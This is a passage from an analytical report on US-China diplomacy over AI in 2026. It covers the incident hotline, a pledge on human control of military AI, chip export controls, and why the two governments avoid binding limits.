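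The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the American term, but Chinese officials have kept writing "AI" in their own statements, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi talked about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence at the same meeting. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would need one definition that both governments accepted.

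The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two men agreed on. Governments often leave things out of their accounts of meetings, so Bessent may well be right about what was said. But in 2024 both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons in nearly the same words, and this time they did not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new promise would work.

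Bessent also described the promise in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target. Under the second, a general could order an attack and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Both armed forces are investing in autonomous weapons, so the first version would restrict them a lot. The second would restrict them little, since few commanders want software to start a war on its own.

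### Will the channel work?

Neither government has defined an AI incident, and Berkowitz noted in September that it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. An American official, for instance, might want to hear about a stolen Chinese model, while a Chinese official might regard the theft as an internal matter. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, but neither September text includes that condition.

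China has sometimes refused to use its existing channels with the US. It cancelled military maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023 its defence minister declined a call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The maritime talks resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, still see those talks as a useful model. They argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both.

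A dialogue also needs officials who can act on what they hear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, or the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process". The exchange due in November would have been an early sign of which one the dialogue would become. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his remarks after the meeting nor Xinhua's reports mention a new session.

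### Two uses of the American lead

Bessent told CNBC in May that talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead". Before the September talks, he told Curi and Caputo that the US "remains the leader in AI" (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). After meeting He Lifeng, Bessent called the two countries the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Chinese officials do not accept that ranking in public. Announcing the talks in May, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

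Trump, by contrast, was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also said that slowing down would help China catch up. By November Bessent was also arguing that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

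The two positions are compatible. A government that feels secure in its lead can hold talks without reducing that lead, whereas a limit on development might reduce it. Bessent also had a political reason for his wording, because an American audience that distrusts China will accept talks more readily if they seem to result from American strength.

His claim is hard to test, because the US has been ahead for the whole period. Its lead shrank after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and grew again by late November, but Trump and Xi announced something on AI at every meeting. They had planned the meetings long before, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* had already forecast four of them for 2026. The timing of the agreements therefore followed the diplomatic calendar more closely than the size of the lead.

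That does not show that the lead is unimportant, since nothing the two governments agreed to would have changed it. Trump's refusal to slow down fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a state that is comfortably ahead refuses a deal. It can also fit Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leading state may reject pausing alone but accept a joint pause. Trump's argument about China catching up applies to pausing alone, and he has not said publicly what he would do if China offered to stop as well.

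### What China wants from the talks

Guo said the purpose of talking was to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. In September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi put more weight on safety in Shenzhen, but in September the Foreign Ministry had pushed back against American AI companies that wanted to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo reported.

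Outside analysts think Beijing also has other aims. CSIS thinks China is trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls while its economy is struggling. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier AI talks under Biden partly as a way to stabilise its overall relationship with the US, much as it had treated climate talks. The US had put its National Security Council and State Department in charge of the AI talks and was more interested in specific risks. In 2026 both governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators, which is closer to the Chinese approach.

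China has objected to American chip controls throughout this period. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, it published principles for governing AI that opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It raised the controls again at the Geneva talks in 2024. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect China to use any dialogue as a pretext to repeat this complaint.

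The US has made its chip decisions separately from the AI talks:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government |
| By May 2026 | The US has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens controls, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent |
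| 19 November 2026 | The new rule takes effect on the day Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The H200 sales could have been an inducement, but Trump did not ask for restraint on AI in return. Chinese companies have not been very eager to buy the chips either. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If he is right, H200s are worth less to Beijing than China's shortage of computing power would suggest, and Washington might have to offer better chips or a promise of lasting supply.

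The November rule is a small test of whether pressure ruins talks. Xi met Trump as planned and called for more coordination on AI safety, so the dispute over chips did not lead China to break off a form of cooperation that required little of it. It is still unclear whether China would accept a more demanding form under the same pressure. If Beijing had hoped that the dialogue would protect it from new controls, it now has less reason to take part.

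MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the dialogue. They want a modest exchange of technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, not a negotiation. Such talks would probably be easier to sustain, because neither side could stall them to win a concession elsewhere. But they would not produce limits on AI, since China would get nothing in exchange for accepting any.

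### Danger, but of which kind?

Governments wrote about catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 but said much less about it in Paris in 2025, when models were far more capable. This suggests that agreement depends on how much danger officials perceive, not only on how capable AI is. In Washington, perceived danger rose again in 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, members of the Trump administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, according to ChinaFile.

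The two governments have found common ground mainly on dangers they can reduce without slowing AI development, such as misuse by criminals or mistaking an accident for an attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each country gains if the other handles these problems well. Loss of control is different because many people who worry about it want developers to slow down, which both governments have publicly rejected.

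Trump's worry about China catching up fits deadlock, but it would also make sense in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Kratsios's objection is closer to deadlock, because he rejects international control whether or not China accepts it. The way to tell these games apart would be to offer either government a joint limit with good inspections and see how it replied, but neither has publicly made the other such an offer.

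### Promises that need no inspectors

None of the US-China agreements requires inspections. Each government can see whether the other answers the phone, but the promises about weapons are hard to check. The two countries have no agreement on chips or large data centres, where inspections could be most useful.

This is roughly what Coe and Vaynman would expect, but it would also happen if neither government wanted limits, however easy inspection was. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials value the talks themselves for the insight they give into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, and may say less because of it.

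Bessent expects the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. At first they might share only general methods. If they later compared results for particular models, each would learn something about what the other's AI could do in a cyberattack. Comparing results would be the first step in the record to require a noticeable sacrifice of security, so it would better test whether the two governments trust each other.

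### A change of president, and no vote in the Senate

The clearest sign that domestic politics matters is that the US endorsed the Bletchley declaration but refused to endorse the Paris statement. The US was ahead of China both times, and AI had become more powerful in between, but a new administration took a different view of regulation. However, the texts also differed, and Britain, which had hosted Bletchley, refused to endorse the Paris statement too. A year after Paris, the same US administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI.

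There is no sign yet of the advantage hawks are supposed to have in making peace. Biden obtained the promise on nuclear weapons and Trump obtained the incident channel. Neither result was a treaty, so neither president had to persuade a doubtful Senate. A hawk's reputation would matter more if a president had to defend a real sacrifice.

In September 2026, the main public resistance to an AI slowdown came from the US and Chinese governments rather than from AI companies. Several heads of American AI companies had called that year for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards, and some in the industry wanted to slow development. The US administration rejected a slowdown, citing the race with China. The companies may have been asking for something they expected the government to refuse, or for rules that would also bind their competitors.

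Officials within one government can also disagree. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. Much depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That is somewhat reassuring for the next two years, but less so after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

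Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of the meeting, because they have yet to settle the tariff cuts they discussed earlier in the year, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was a fairly easy area to show results in, compared with AI and chips. Progress on farm trade could also help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in the midterm elections.
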